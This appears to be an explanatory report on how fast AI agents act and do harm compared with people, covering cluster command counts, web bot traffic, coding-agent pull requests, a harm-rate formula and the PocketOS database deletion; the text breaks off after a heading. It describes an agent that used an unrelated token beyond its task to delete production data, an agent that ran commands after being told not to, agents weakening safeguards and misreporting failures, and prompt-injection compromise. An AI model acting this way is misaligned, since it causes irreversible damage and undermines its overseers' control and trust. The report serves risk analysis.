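# How fast AI agents act compared with people, and how fast they can do harm

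## What decides how fast an AI agent can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act and then responds to the results. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent works through a task, such as repairing a program or sorting a year of invoices, in a series of actions. Each action is one command or request that reads or changes something outside the agent, such as a file, a web page or a database.

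Businesses already use agents to write software and handle routine work with limited supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points to the difficulty of overseeing systems that act at "superhuman speed and scale". Agents issue commands more often than people do, many of them can run at once, and they do not stop at night. An agent can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone looks, whereas a person would notice it after making it once. But pace is only part of the problem, because some of the worst damage takes a single command, and slow harm also grows large if nobody is watching.

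### The loop, and where the time goes

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model has no memory between calls and cannot act by itself. The harness sends it the task and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back, and the model replies again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when time runs out.

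An agent's pace depends on how long the model takes to write each step and how long the tools take to run, because the model cannot choose its next action until the last result arrives. Wiedmann and colleagues timed both while coding agents worked on scientific tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The models typically took between 2.4 and 4.6 seconds to write each step (one call to the model), and the agents completed 3.6 to 7.2 steps a minute. Tools took 54 to 73% of the time. The slowest agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, spent 73% of its time waiting for tools, so it would have managed only about five steps a minute even if the model had answered instantly.

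Yuan, Nayak and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026). They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with smaller open-weight models on data analysis, programming and web research, and the model took 71 to 98% of the time. Much of the gap is probably due to the type of work, because running a scientific model on a graphics processor takes far longer than opening a file. Tool waits also vary widely within one kind of task. On a web-browsing test in *SPORK* (2026), a paper about shortening these waits, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an application that spent 90% of its running time on experiments.

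An agent that works step by step manages a handful of actions a minute, or a few dozen if its tools are quick. It can request several tools in one step, but *SPORK* reports that only 15 to 25% of calls on two common tests could run alongside the previous call.

An agent can avoid this limit by writing a script. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. Ordinarily, the agent requests each person's expenses separately, and each request needs a pass through the model that takes hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Instead, the agent can write one short script that fetches all 20 sets of expenses at the same time, adds them up and returns the names of the two or three people who overspent. Anthropic says that putting 20 or more calls into one block of code saves 19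 or more passes through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which concerns an open standard for connecting agents to other systems, adds that code can also handle loops and if-statements without waiting for the model.

The script is fast because the model no longer reads a result between requests, but one of those results might have shown it that something was wrong. Suppose a script deletes one record every hundredth of a second, or 6,000 in a minute. An agent deleting one record per action, at four actions a minute, would need 25 hours to delete as many. A log of the agent's commands would show one action, the launch of the script, while a log at the database would show 6,000 requests. Both counts are right, so an action rate means little unless you know where the actions were counted. In what follows, the launch counts as one action, and everything the script changes counts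 as the effect of that action.

### Four routes to fast harm

The most obvious factor in how fast an agent can do harm is how fast it acts. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured agents on a Harvard computing cluster issuing commands at about 21 times the human rate. If the same fraction of commands is harmful for agents as for people, agents would issue harmful commands about 21 times as fast.

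Scale, meaning how many agents act at the same time, multiplies that rate. One operator can start a hundred copies of an agent, or a hundred separate customers can run the same product. Either way, the copies share a model, so a fault in it can show up in all of them at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, treats such a fault as a common shock, which spreading the work over more agents does not reduce. Agents that share hardware can also slow each other down. When Yuan and colleagues raised the limit on agents sharing one two-processor server from 15 to 25, text generation for each request fell from about 30 tokens (word fragments) a second to about 10. An operator who wants many fast agents therefore has to pay for more hardware.

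Reach is how much a single action can change, from one record to a whole database. An agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, but the damage came from the command's reach rather than the agent's speed, because a person typing the same command would have lost the same data.

Agents can also work without pausing. The agents on the Harvard cluster kept working through nights and weekends. An agent is no faster at night than during the day, but the people who might notice what it is doing are asleep. Agents can also keep going after repeated failure. Yuan and colleagues recorded one run of 786 turns, in a configuration where 95% of 2,757 attempts to edit a file failed and the agent mostly kept retrying. A person would have given up or asked for help long before. The run took place in a test environment and hurt nobody.

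### Response time

Response time is the time to detect a problem, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to stop it.

An agent's speed most directly hurts people's ability to detect harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that an agent may edit or delete files silently. People may then first learn of a problem when a customer complains.

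Deciding whether to halt a system takes time because unusual activity may be legitimate, halting a working system is disruptive, and the person who sees the problem may lack the authority to halt anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people work out what is happening, but says this stage is optional because an automated limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody foresaw and specified those events, and that agents often operate in situations nobody foresaw.

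Stopping an agent can mean killing a process, cutting a machine off from the network, revoking access tokens or freezing accounts (*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, 2026), and these take different amounts of work. Closing the agent's window may leave its script running, and revoking one token leaves any others active. Stopping harm takes time even when software does it. *AIR* (2026) describes an automated system for handling incidents caused by agents. The system confirmed incidents in a small fraction of the agent's own running time, but containing and repairing them typically took about as long as the agent's run.

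### A simple model

These quantities fit into one line of arithmetic:

harm before the stop = number of agents × action rate × harm per action × response time

The action rate here counts only harmful actions, so if one action in ten does damage, the rate to use is a tenth of the total. Nagaraj and Lee use a similar formula, adapted from the way banks estimate losses on loans. In it, the expected harm from an agent is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", which corresponds to reach. The formula above also accounts for time, which their formula for a single agent leaves out.

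This example uses invented round numbers. The response time is 16 minutes in every case, and each harmful action spoils one record. The last column gives the response time that would limit the damage in each case to the amount the person does.

| Who acts | Harmful actions a minute | Records spoiled in 16 minutes | Response time needed to match the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.2 | about 3 | 16 minutes |
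| One agent | 4 | 64 | 48 seconds |
| 100 agents | 400 | 6,400 | about half a second |

An attentive supervisor with a stop button might be able to stop an agent within 48 seconds, but nobody can do so within half a second. At that speed, either a machine has to stop the agent or people have to reduce beforehand how much harm each action can do.

The formula also shows how much harm an agent can do when nobody checks it overnight. If an agent goes wrong at six in the evening and the first person to look arrives at eight the next morning, detection alone takes 840 minutes. In that time, a single agent at four harmful actions a minute spoils 3,360 records. Without any increase in speed or in the number of agents, that is more than half of what the hundred agents did in 16 minutes.

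The table holds response time fixed, which is a questionable assumption because fast harm is often easy to notice. For example, the 16 minutes might consist of ten for detection, four for the decision and two for stopping, with detection coming from an alarm that sounds after 40 spoiled records. The slow person would take 200 minutes to set off the alarm. One agent would set it off after ten minutes and spoil 64 records in all, as before. A hundred agents would set it off in six seconds and spoil 2,440 records instead of 6,400, with 40 spoiled before the alarm and 2,400 while people decide and act. With this kind of alarm, nearly all the harm from speed happens after detection.

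### One action that destroys everything, and harm that spreads

The formula assumes that harm accumulates evenly and that there is always more to destroy. Suppose the database holds 1,000 records. One agent deleting four a minute would take 250 minutes to empty it, so a response time of 16 minutes would save most of the data. A hundred agents would empty it in two and a half minutes, and the table's figure of 6,400 would be more records than the database holds. The outcome therefore depends on whether the response time is shorter than the time to harm, meaning the time from the first harmful action to serious damage.

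If one command can delete the whole database, the time to harm shrinks to the time that command takes to run, and cutting the response time from 16 minutes to one saves none of the data. A backup may still turn a permanent loss into a few hours of repair. But restoring a system requires a safe earlier state to return to, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and some actions, such as leaking a document, leave none. Here, an action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone with a tolerable amount of money and effort.

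Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that only prevention, not detection, can work against irreversible harm. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fails where a person or a program checks a command before it runs, though one could fairly call such a check prevention. Their result does show that better monitoring after the fact cannot make up for giving an agent too much reach.

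Harm that spreads breaks the formula in another way. A malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine grows in proportion to its own size, so the harm doubles at a fixed interval:

harm before the stop = starting harm × 2^(response time ÷ doubling interval)

If one machine is affected at the start and the number doubles every four minutes, a response time of eight minutes leaves four affected machines, 16 minutes leaves 16, and 32 minutes leaves 256. Doubling the response time therefore squares the number of affected machines, instead of doubling the harm as in the earlier formula, until few reachable machines remain unaffected. The spread also gets harder to stop over time, because each copy can spread on its own and halting the original doesn't halt the others.

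Problems can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, whether an outbreak grows depends on how the agents are connected, and dividing them into separate groups helps contain it. But a compromised agent may also persuade other agents through ordinary messages, and separating their technical connections is not enough to stop that.

### Accident, compromise, misuse and misbehaviour

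None of this arithmetic depends on why the agent did harm. The cause matters because it affects which numbers go into the formula.

In an accident, the agent tries to do its task and gets it wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a compromise, an outsider steers the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it will read (prompt injection). In a mild case, employees talked Claude into giving them steep discounts at the same shop. In misuse, the agent's own user directs the harm. In misbehaviour, the agent pursues something nobody asked for. Zheng and colleagues warn, for example, that agents may weaken safeguards to complete a task.

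These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. A log that shows an agent switching off a safety check may be as consistent with an accident as with misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), groups risks more broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse falls under malicious use, while accidents and misbehaviour are malfunctions. Compromise fits both groups, since a malicious person exploits a weakness in somebody else's agent.

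An attacker can choose when and where an agent does harm, whereas an accident happens at whatever time and in whatever system the agent is working. Nagaraj and Lee base their account of deliberate attacks on this difference. Someone who has taken over an agent, or is misusing their own, can start on a Friday night, target the system where one action has the widest effect, and run as many agents as they can afford.

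The response also depends on the cause of the harm. After an accident or a compromise, the agent's owner wants to stop it and usually can. In a case of misuse, the owner is causing the harm, so the victim or the company that supplies the model has to detect it, and the owner can restart the agent after it is first stopped. In a case of misbehaviour, the owner would want to intervene but may learn of the problem late. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, including reports that conceal failures.

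## Counts of agent and human actions on a computing cluster and on the web

The harm formula uses an action rate and a number of agents, and researchers can count both without knowing what the agents are for. The most careful count of the action rate comes from a university computing cluster, where agents and people use the same machines and leave the same kinds of traces. Counts from the web and from code-hosting sites cover far more agents, but it is often hard to tell which activity comes from agents.

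### Commands on the Harvard cluster

Zheng and colleagues collected logs from Harvard's research cluster, a shared system of more than 1,740 machines, from 7 July to 1 August 2026. In those 26 days, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs. A job is a program that a user submits with a request for processors, memory and time, and a scheduler starts it when those resources are free. Users edit files, compile programs and submit jobs on shared machines called login nodes.

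Agents run under their users' own accounts, so an account name does not show whether a person or an agent issued a command. The researchers instead traced each running program, or process, back through the processes that started it, using the operating system's records. A monitor on the login nodes read the list of processes five times a second. The researchers attributed a process to an agent if it descended from a known agent product, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot, and to a person if it descended from a terminal session with no agent anywhere in the chain. They excluded all other processes.

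Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, or about one every 17 seconds. People issued 0.17, or about one every six minutes, so the agents' rate was 20.8 times as high. It was just below the 3.6 to 7.2 steps a minute that Wiedmann and colleagues timed on scientific tasks, so the cluster's agents do not seem to have been unusually fast. The ratio is large as much because people issued commands slowly as because agents issued them quickly. People read, think, take breaks and type for long stretches inside an editor, and none of that counts as a command.

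Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. They also used 29.1% of the processor time and 42.7% of the graphics-processor time. Per person, they submitted about 5.2 times as many jobs as other users and used about 1.7 times as much ordinary processor time and 3.1 times as much graphics-processor time. These gaps are all much smaller than the gap in commands.

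### Twenty times the commands, twice the cycles

The gap was also small when Zheng and colleagues timed whole experiment cycles. A cycle runs from one job submission by a user or agent to their next, with checking on the job and editing something in between. The median cycle took agents 16.3 minutes and people 30.1 minutes. The agents' lead had almost disappeared by the three-hour mark.

| Time since the first submission | Agents' cycles finished | People's cycles finished |
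|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| 30 minutes | 65.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 hour | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| 3 hours | 91.3% | 88.8% |

At 3.53 commands a minute, an agent issues about 58 commands in a 16.3-minute cycle, while a person, at 0.17 a minute, issues about five in a 30.1-minute cycle. The agent's rate is about twenty times higher because it issues about 11 times as many commands per cycle and finishes each cycle in a little over half the time. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different sets of data.

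Many of the agents' extra commands do things that a person does without issuing a command. Someone who opens a file in an editor, scrolls through it, changes a dozen lines and saves it has issued one command. An agent often cannot take in a 10,000-line file at once, so it prints the file in slices and makes its changes through further commands. For every 100 jobs submitted, agents made 432.7 calls to tools that read or edit files and people made 15.4, a ratio of 28. People launched interactive editors 3.5 times per 100 jobs, compared with 0.02 times for agents. Counting lines changed instead of commands would probably have shown a much narrower gap.

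Waiting also limits how much time a fast agent can save. Suppose a person's cycle takes 30 minutes, half spent waiting for a job and half spent reading and editing. An agent that read and edited 20 times as fast would cut the second half to 45 seconds, but the cycle would still take nearly 16 minutes. *Glite ARF* (2026), which describes software for running research projects with teams of coding agents, reports a similar imbalance in the logs of a language-processing project. About a quarter of the 17,915 commands were the software's own checks and record-keeping, but these took only about 1% of the running time. Experiments took up most of the rest.

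It is hard to say how much of the Harvard result is due to waiting. The median agent job ran for 193 seconds, only about a fifth of a 16-minute cycle, not counting time in the queue. People's jobs ran for a median of 278 seconds, so part of the agents' lead may come from submitting shorter jobs. Among agents' jobs, 32.7% finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's.

Agents often submit a job just to find out whether a script works. They cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, while people cancelled 2.3%. The median gap after a cancellation was 3.2 minutes for agents and 32.5 minutes for people. The difference is tenfold when nobody has to wait for a job to finish, compared with twofold when somebody usually does. This suggests that waiting accounts for a fair part of the result.

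More cycles do not necessarily mean more progress, either. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people, so they wasted fewer cycles on that mistake, at least within a session. But agents usually start a new session without what they learned in the last one. Among agent users whose jobs failed, 57% had at least one failure recur in the same form on a separate occasion, typically about nine hours later.

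### Weak points in the Harvard comparison

The study compares two groups of people at one time, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to run agents may differ from those who do not. A student who trains hundreds of small models may take up an agent sooner than a chemist who runs one long simulation a week, but would have submitted more jobs even without it. A study that followed the same users before and after they adopted an agent would be more convincing. Differences between the groups affect the share of jobs and the cycle times more than the command rate, since few people in any field issue a command every 17 seconds for long.

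The way the researchers sorted and sampled commands could also have made the measured ratio of 20.8 too low. If someone started an agent from a terminal and the researchers' list did not include that product, they counted its commands as a person's, which raised the human rate. The monitor also took readings only every fifth of a second, so it missed some commands that started and finished between two readings. Zheng and colleagues do not expect this to bias the results, but agents use more of the small file commands that finish quickly, so the monitor may have missed more agent commands than human ones.

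Scripts could have had the opposite effect, because the monitor may record a hundred processes when an agent launches a single script. Scripts may therefore have issued some of the 3.53 commands a minute. The figures also cover only the login nodes of one university during less than four weeks of summer. A ratio of "about twenty" is safer to cite than 20.8, and even that may not hold for agents that answer customer emails or process invoices.

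### What a web request counts

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, and its public dashboard, Radar, attributed about 57% of requests to bots. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, Prince had first expected bots to overtake people at the end of 2027, and had then moved his estimate to early 2027. Some coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), attributed the whole bot share to AI agents.

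A request is a message sent to a web server to get one item. When a person opens a news article, the browser first requests the page itself, in a format called HTML, and then separately requests each picture, font and script on it. A program that needs only the text can request the HTML and ignore the rest. Cloudflare (2026) sorts responses into 16 types of content, and visitors to Radar can filter the chart of bots and people by type.

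The 57% covers only HTML. People still make most web requests across all content types. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Radar's data to put bots at 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026.

Both percentages can be right. Suppose a person opens one page that loads 30 pictures and other files, while a bot fetches only the HTML of two pages. The bot has made two of the three HTML requests, or 67%, but only two of the 33 requests overall, or 6%. The HTML figure is closer to a count of pages opened, so it is arguably better for comparing what bots and people look at, but it is a poor basis for claims about the whole internet.

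flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* makes that complaint in the strongest terms and adds that Cloudflare sells a product that charges crawlers for access. The charge of lying seems excessive, given that Prince called the data "a bit messy" in a second post and that anyone can change the filter on the dashboard. But Cloudflare does have a commercial interest in the headline, and the announcement was much broader than the data behind it.

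Other companies' counts do not settle the matter, because no company can see the whole web and there is no standard method of counting. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French security company Thales puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 and says they overtook people in 2023. The bot share also varies by region. In June, SiliconANGLE gave it as 68.6% for North America, while people still led in Asia, Oceania and South America.

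### Crawlers, and agents acting for users

Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as "any non-human Internet traffic". That includes search engine crawlers, programs that check whether a site is working, and scrapers that copy prices, all of which existed long before language models. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, said that bots had long outnumbered people by this measure, and called the latest change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

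Much of the crawling that Cloudflare measures has nothing to do with a user's task. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 collected training data for AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix search, training and agent use made over 36%, which leaves less than 12% for crawlers with any other single purpose. A training crawler copies pages in bulk to build a dataset. It need not contain a language model, and it does not choose its next step to complete a task for someone. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" has crossed the halfway mark, but the number they give is for all non-human traffic, including training crawlers.

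Sources disagree even on how the crawlers rank. flyingpenguin ranks search crawlers first among bots by a factor of two, while Weiss and colleagues describe pure search crawling as a small and declining share. They probably disagree because Google's crawler gathers pages for both search and AI products, so it can be counted in either category.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers that fetch current information such as prices or news, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and make purchases. The company, which sells protection against bots, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites and apps in 2025. In December 2025, training crawlers accounted for 74% of AI-driven traffic, scrapers for 24% and agents for 1.7%.

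Agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, the figure that news reports picked up. That is about 80 times the previous year's traffic, but HUMAN Security itself points out that the 2024 volume was very low. The agents mostly browsed, with 77% of their activity on product and search pages, 8.8% on account management pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. If that split held in December, agent activity on checkout pages made up about four in every 10,000 AI-driven interactions.

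The true share of agents at the end of 2026 is probably higher. HUMAN Security's figures are a year old, and agent traffic was growing quickly at the end of the period they cover. Detection is also unreliable, because some agents use an ordinary browser and behave much like a person. Osmonbekov reports that such agents routinely get past traditional filters, so they may be counted as people. The sample is also skewed, because it covers only HUMAN Security's customers, and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to retail, media and travel sites. Still, nothing in these reports suggests that agents acting for users make most of the bot requests on the web.

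A request is also a small unit of work. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, said that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. SiliconANGLE suggests that a chatbot looking for shoes may search up to 5,000 websites, where a person would visit four or five. Both figures are estimates, not measurements, and they are too far apart to be of much use, but they show how the number of requests can rise while the number of agents and the number of people using them stay the same.

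Nearly all of these requests only read something, which can add to the site owner's server costs but doesn't change the site. Data from businesses that let software connect directly to their systems may better show what agents do. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe reported that agents issue 70% of the commands used to access its data this way. That figure also covers access to data and gives little information about changes to it.

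### Pull requests by coding agents

Code-hosting sites count pull requests, which are closer to finished work than individual actions are. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the program's owners can review and then accept (merge) or reject. One pull request may result from dozens or hundreds of an agent's actions.

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report compiled from the company's own platform data. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

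That is an average of about 2,500 pull requests a minute. If each one took an agent half an hour, it would take about 76,000 agents working without a break. The half hour is a guess, but there must have been roughly that many agents at work. Agents probably did not become six times as fast in six months, so most of the growth must have come from people giving them more work. One person can keep several agents busy. In the project that *Glite ARF* describes, up to twelve tasks ran at the same time.

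Rojas notes that GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so 40% is a minimum. Counts by outsiders are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an independent tracker, found an agent's mark on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October. Private projects, which outsiders cannot sample, may explain some of the difference.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted far fewer agent commits, or saved changes, than GitHub's figures imply. It searched 180 million repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their projects, for agents' marks on commits. At the peak, between December 2025 and March 2026, it attributed just over 320,000 commits a month to agents. GitHub's figures imply that agents started about 18 million pull requests in March alone, and each pull request normally contains at least one commit.

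Such a gap can arise because a search for only one kind of trace can miss an agent almost entirely, as the census itself shows. In an earlier dataset of pull requests, OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by far, with 814,522, but the census found only 843 traces of it in commits. Claude Code left traces in 850,157 commits but appeared in only 5,137 pull requests.

Zheng and colleagues give no breakdown by hour or day to support their remark about nights and weekends on the Harvard cluster. The closest figure they give is the median age of processes, 7.5 days for agents' and 3.6 for people's, but a process can stay open for days while doing nothing. Amplifying found that agents opened only 2.3% fewer pull requests on weekend days than on weekdays. It concludes that coding agents are mostly a workday tool, which is a strange conclusion to draw from such a small dip. Pull requests from GitHub's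 Copilot agent fell by 22% at weekends, while those from Claude Code barely changed.

Projects also merge agents' pull requests faster. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 by people, all from projects written in Java. The median time to merge was 36 minutes for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for the others, even though the agents' changes were larger, at 93 lines against 52. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, so the person who asked for a change may often have been the one who accepted it. A merge after 36 minutes leaves little time for anyone else to notice a mistake, though the comparison does not show how many of the changes contained one.

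### Counting destructive commands

Together, the counts suggest that a single agent takes a few actions a minute, about twenty times as many as a person doing the same kind of work. The number of agents at work also appears to have grown several times over during 2026, much faster than the rate at which each agent acts. None of the counts measures harm. A command that lists files counts the same as one that deletes them, and a pull request counts the same whether it fixes a fault or introduces one.

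Zheng and colleagues counted destructive commands on the Harvard cluster, which is the closest thing to a count of harmful actions. Agents used a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation 23,655 times, and people used it 5,458 times. Per user, agents issued it 5.6 times as often. Agents also issued 5,612 commands to kill running processes, compared with 24 by people. Per user, agents issued 1.8 times as many commands that throw away unsaved changes to code.

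The ratios for deleting files and discarding changes are well below the twentyfold gap in command rate, so a smaller fraction of agents' commands than of people's may be destructive. The comparison is loose because the ratios use totals per user over the whole study, while the command rate is per minute. Many of the deletions were probably routine cleanup of temporary files the agent had made.

Some were clearly mistakes. One form of the delete command takes a folder's name from a variable, and in 3.5% of its uses the variable was empty. This can turn an instruction to delete one folder into one to delete everything on the system. The standard Linux version of the command blocks that instruction by default, and an ordinary user's account lacks permission to delete most files belonging to other people, so even these errors may have destroyed nothing. Zheng and colleagues also found 127 exposed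 access keys in three weeks, though an exposed key does no damage until somebody else finds and uses it.

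## The PocketOS database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database with a single command, which took nine seconds. That is barely enough time for one action, since the median agent on the Harvard cluster issued a command only about every 17 seconds. Many headlines gave the nine seconds as though the agent had been too fast for anyone to stop.

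### From a routine task to a deleted database

Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the product that customers do not use, when its login details did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

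The agent needed permission to do this, so it searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says he did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

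The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Within ten minutes he had alerted, on X, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another senior employee.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

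Some reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, described those hours as a "30-hour outage", which is probably a misreading. By the time Crane wrote his post, he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, although three months of records were missing. The 30 hours were how long he had waited for an answer about those records.

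### The data came back

Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on Sunday. He said Cooper had "got our data restored within 30 minutes", and Cooper gave the same figure (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss", while the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page notes the recovery.

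Railway could restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. For most of the weekend, Crane had good reason to think the deletion was irreversible.

The deletion took nine seconds, Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, and the repair took half an hour once the right people were working on it. Nearly all the rest of the weekend was spent waiting. This slow human response caused most of the harm to the rental companies, which would probably have had their bookings back before they opened on Saturday if Railway had started the repair on Friday afternoon.

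It is not clear why the response was so slow. In his post, Crane quotes Cooper's reply on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out". Perhaps Cooper saw the first message without realising that the data was still missing.

Railway's support staff may also have believed that nothing could be done. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer lost a volume through the same kind of request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might not have reached the chief executive.

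Railway's safeguards do not cover every kind of data loss, either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after erasing data with a command inside the database. Railway replied that its safeguards applied to the deletion of a whole volume, and that this was a very different case.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault, but they agree on the main facts. The agent found a token with far more power than its task required and sent one request, which Railway's system carried out.

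Crane blames Railway for the lack of a confirmation step and for tokens that all carry full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. He also admits that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while a deletion requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to those requests. Cooper's statement to ABC News put more of the blame on a "rogue customer AI". Both sides had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was about to promote a product called Guardrails.

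Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertised protection against destructive commands. He cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment on the PocketOS deletion and printed no reply from either.

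As a result, there is little independent evidence about what the agent was trying to do. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The press called this a confession. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that agents can tell users what they want to hear. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible explanation from the record of the session, and it would probably write an equally fluent one if the true cause were different. There is much better evidence for the request the agent sent, because Railway received it and published the same command that Crane did.

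### What the agent's speed changed

A person could have sent the same request and lost the same data in the same time. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request like any other command with a valid token. People also destroy databases without agents. In muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss*, a Railway customer reports that they "accidentally replaced" a volume two weeks after the PocketOS accident and lost all their production data.

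A better-documented case is from 2017, when an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, ran a delete command on the wrong server. The engineer noticed and cancelled it within a second or two, nearly as fast as anyone could have, but by then only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab lost around six hours of data.

Slowing the PocketOS agent down would not have helped much either. At a twentieth of its speed, it would have taken three minutes instead of nine seconds. To stop it, Crane would still have needed to be watching the screen and to know that the volume held live data.

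The agent's speed did remove some chances to question the deletion. A person would have had to search the files for a token, read the instructions for the delete command and copy out the volume's number. That could easily have taken 15 minutes, and in that time the person might have wondered whether the volume was in use, or a colleague might have asked what they were doing. Abdelwahab adds that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent may not grasp what depends on a volume. The agent got through these steps quickly and, as far as Crane's account goes, didn't mention its plan to anyone, so nobody knew to object.

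However, a pause helps only if someone uses it to check the request, and the lack of a check seems to have mattered more here than the lack of a pause. An agent that waited an hour and then sent the same request unreviewed would have done the same damage. The agent could also have found out which environments used the volume by sending one more request, which would have taken a few seconds.

A high action rate may still make accidents of this kind more frequent. Suppose that one command in a million destroys a database, whether a person or an agent issues it. At the rates on the Harvard cluster, a person who works 2,000 hours a year would destroy one about once every 49 years. An agent working the same hours would destroy one every two years and four months, or every six and a half months if it never stopped. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and agents may be more or less careful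 than people. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes per command can still have more accidents if it issues far more commands.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

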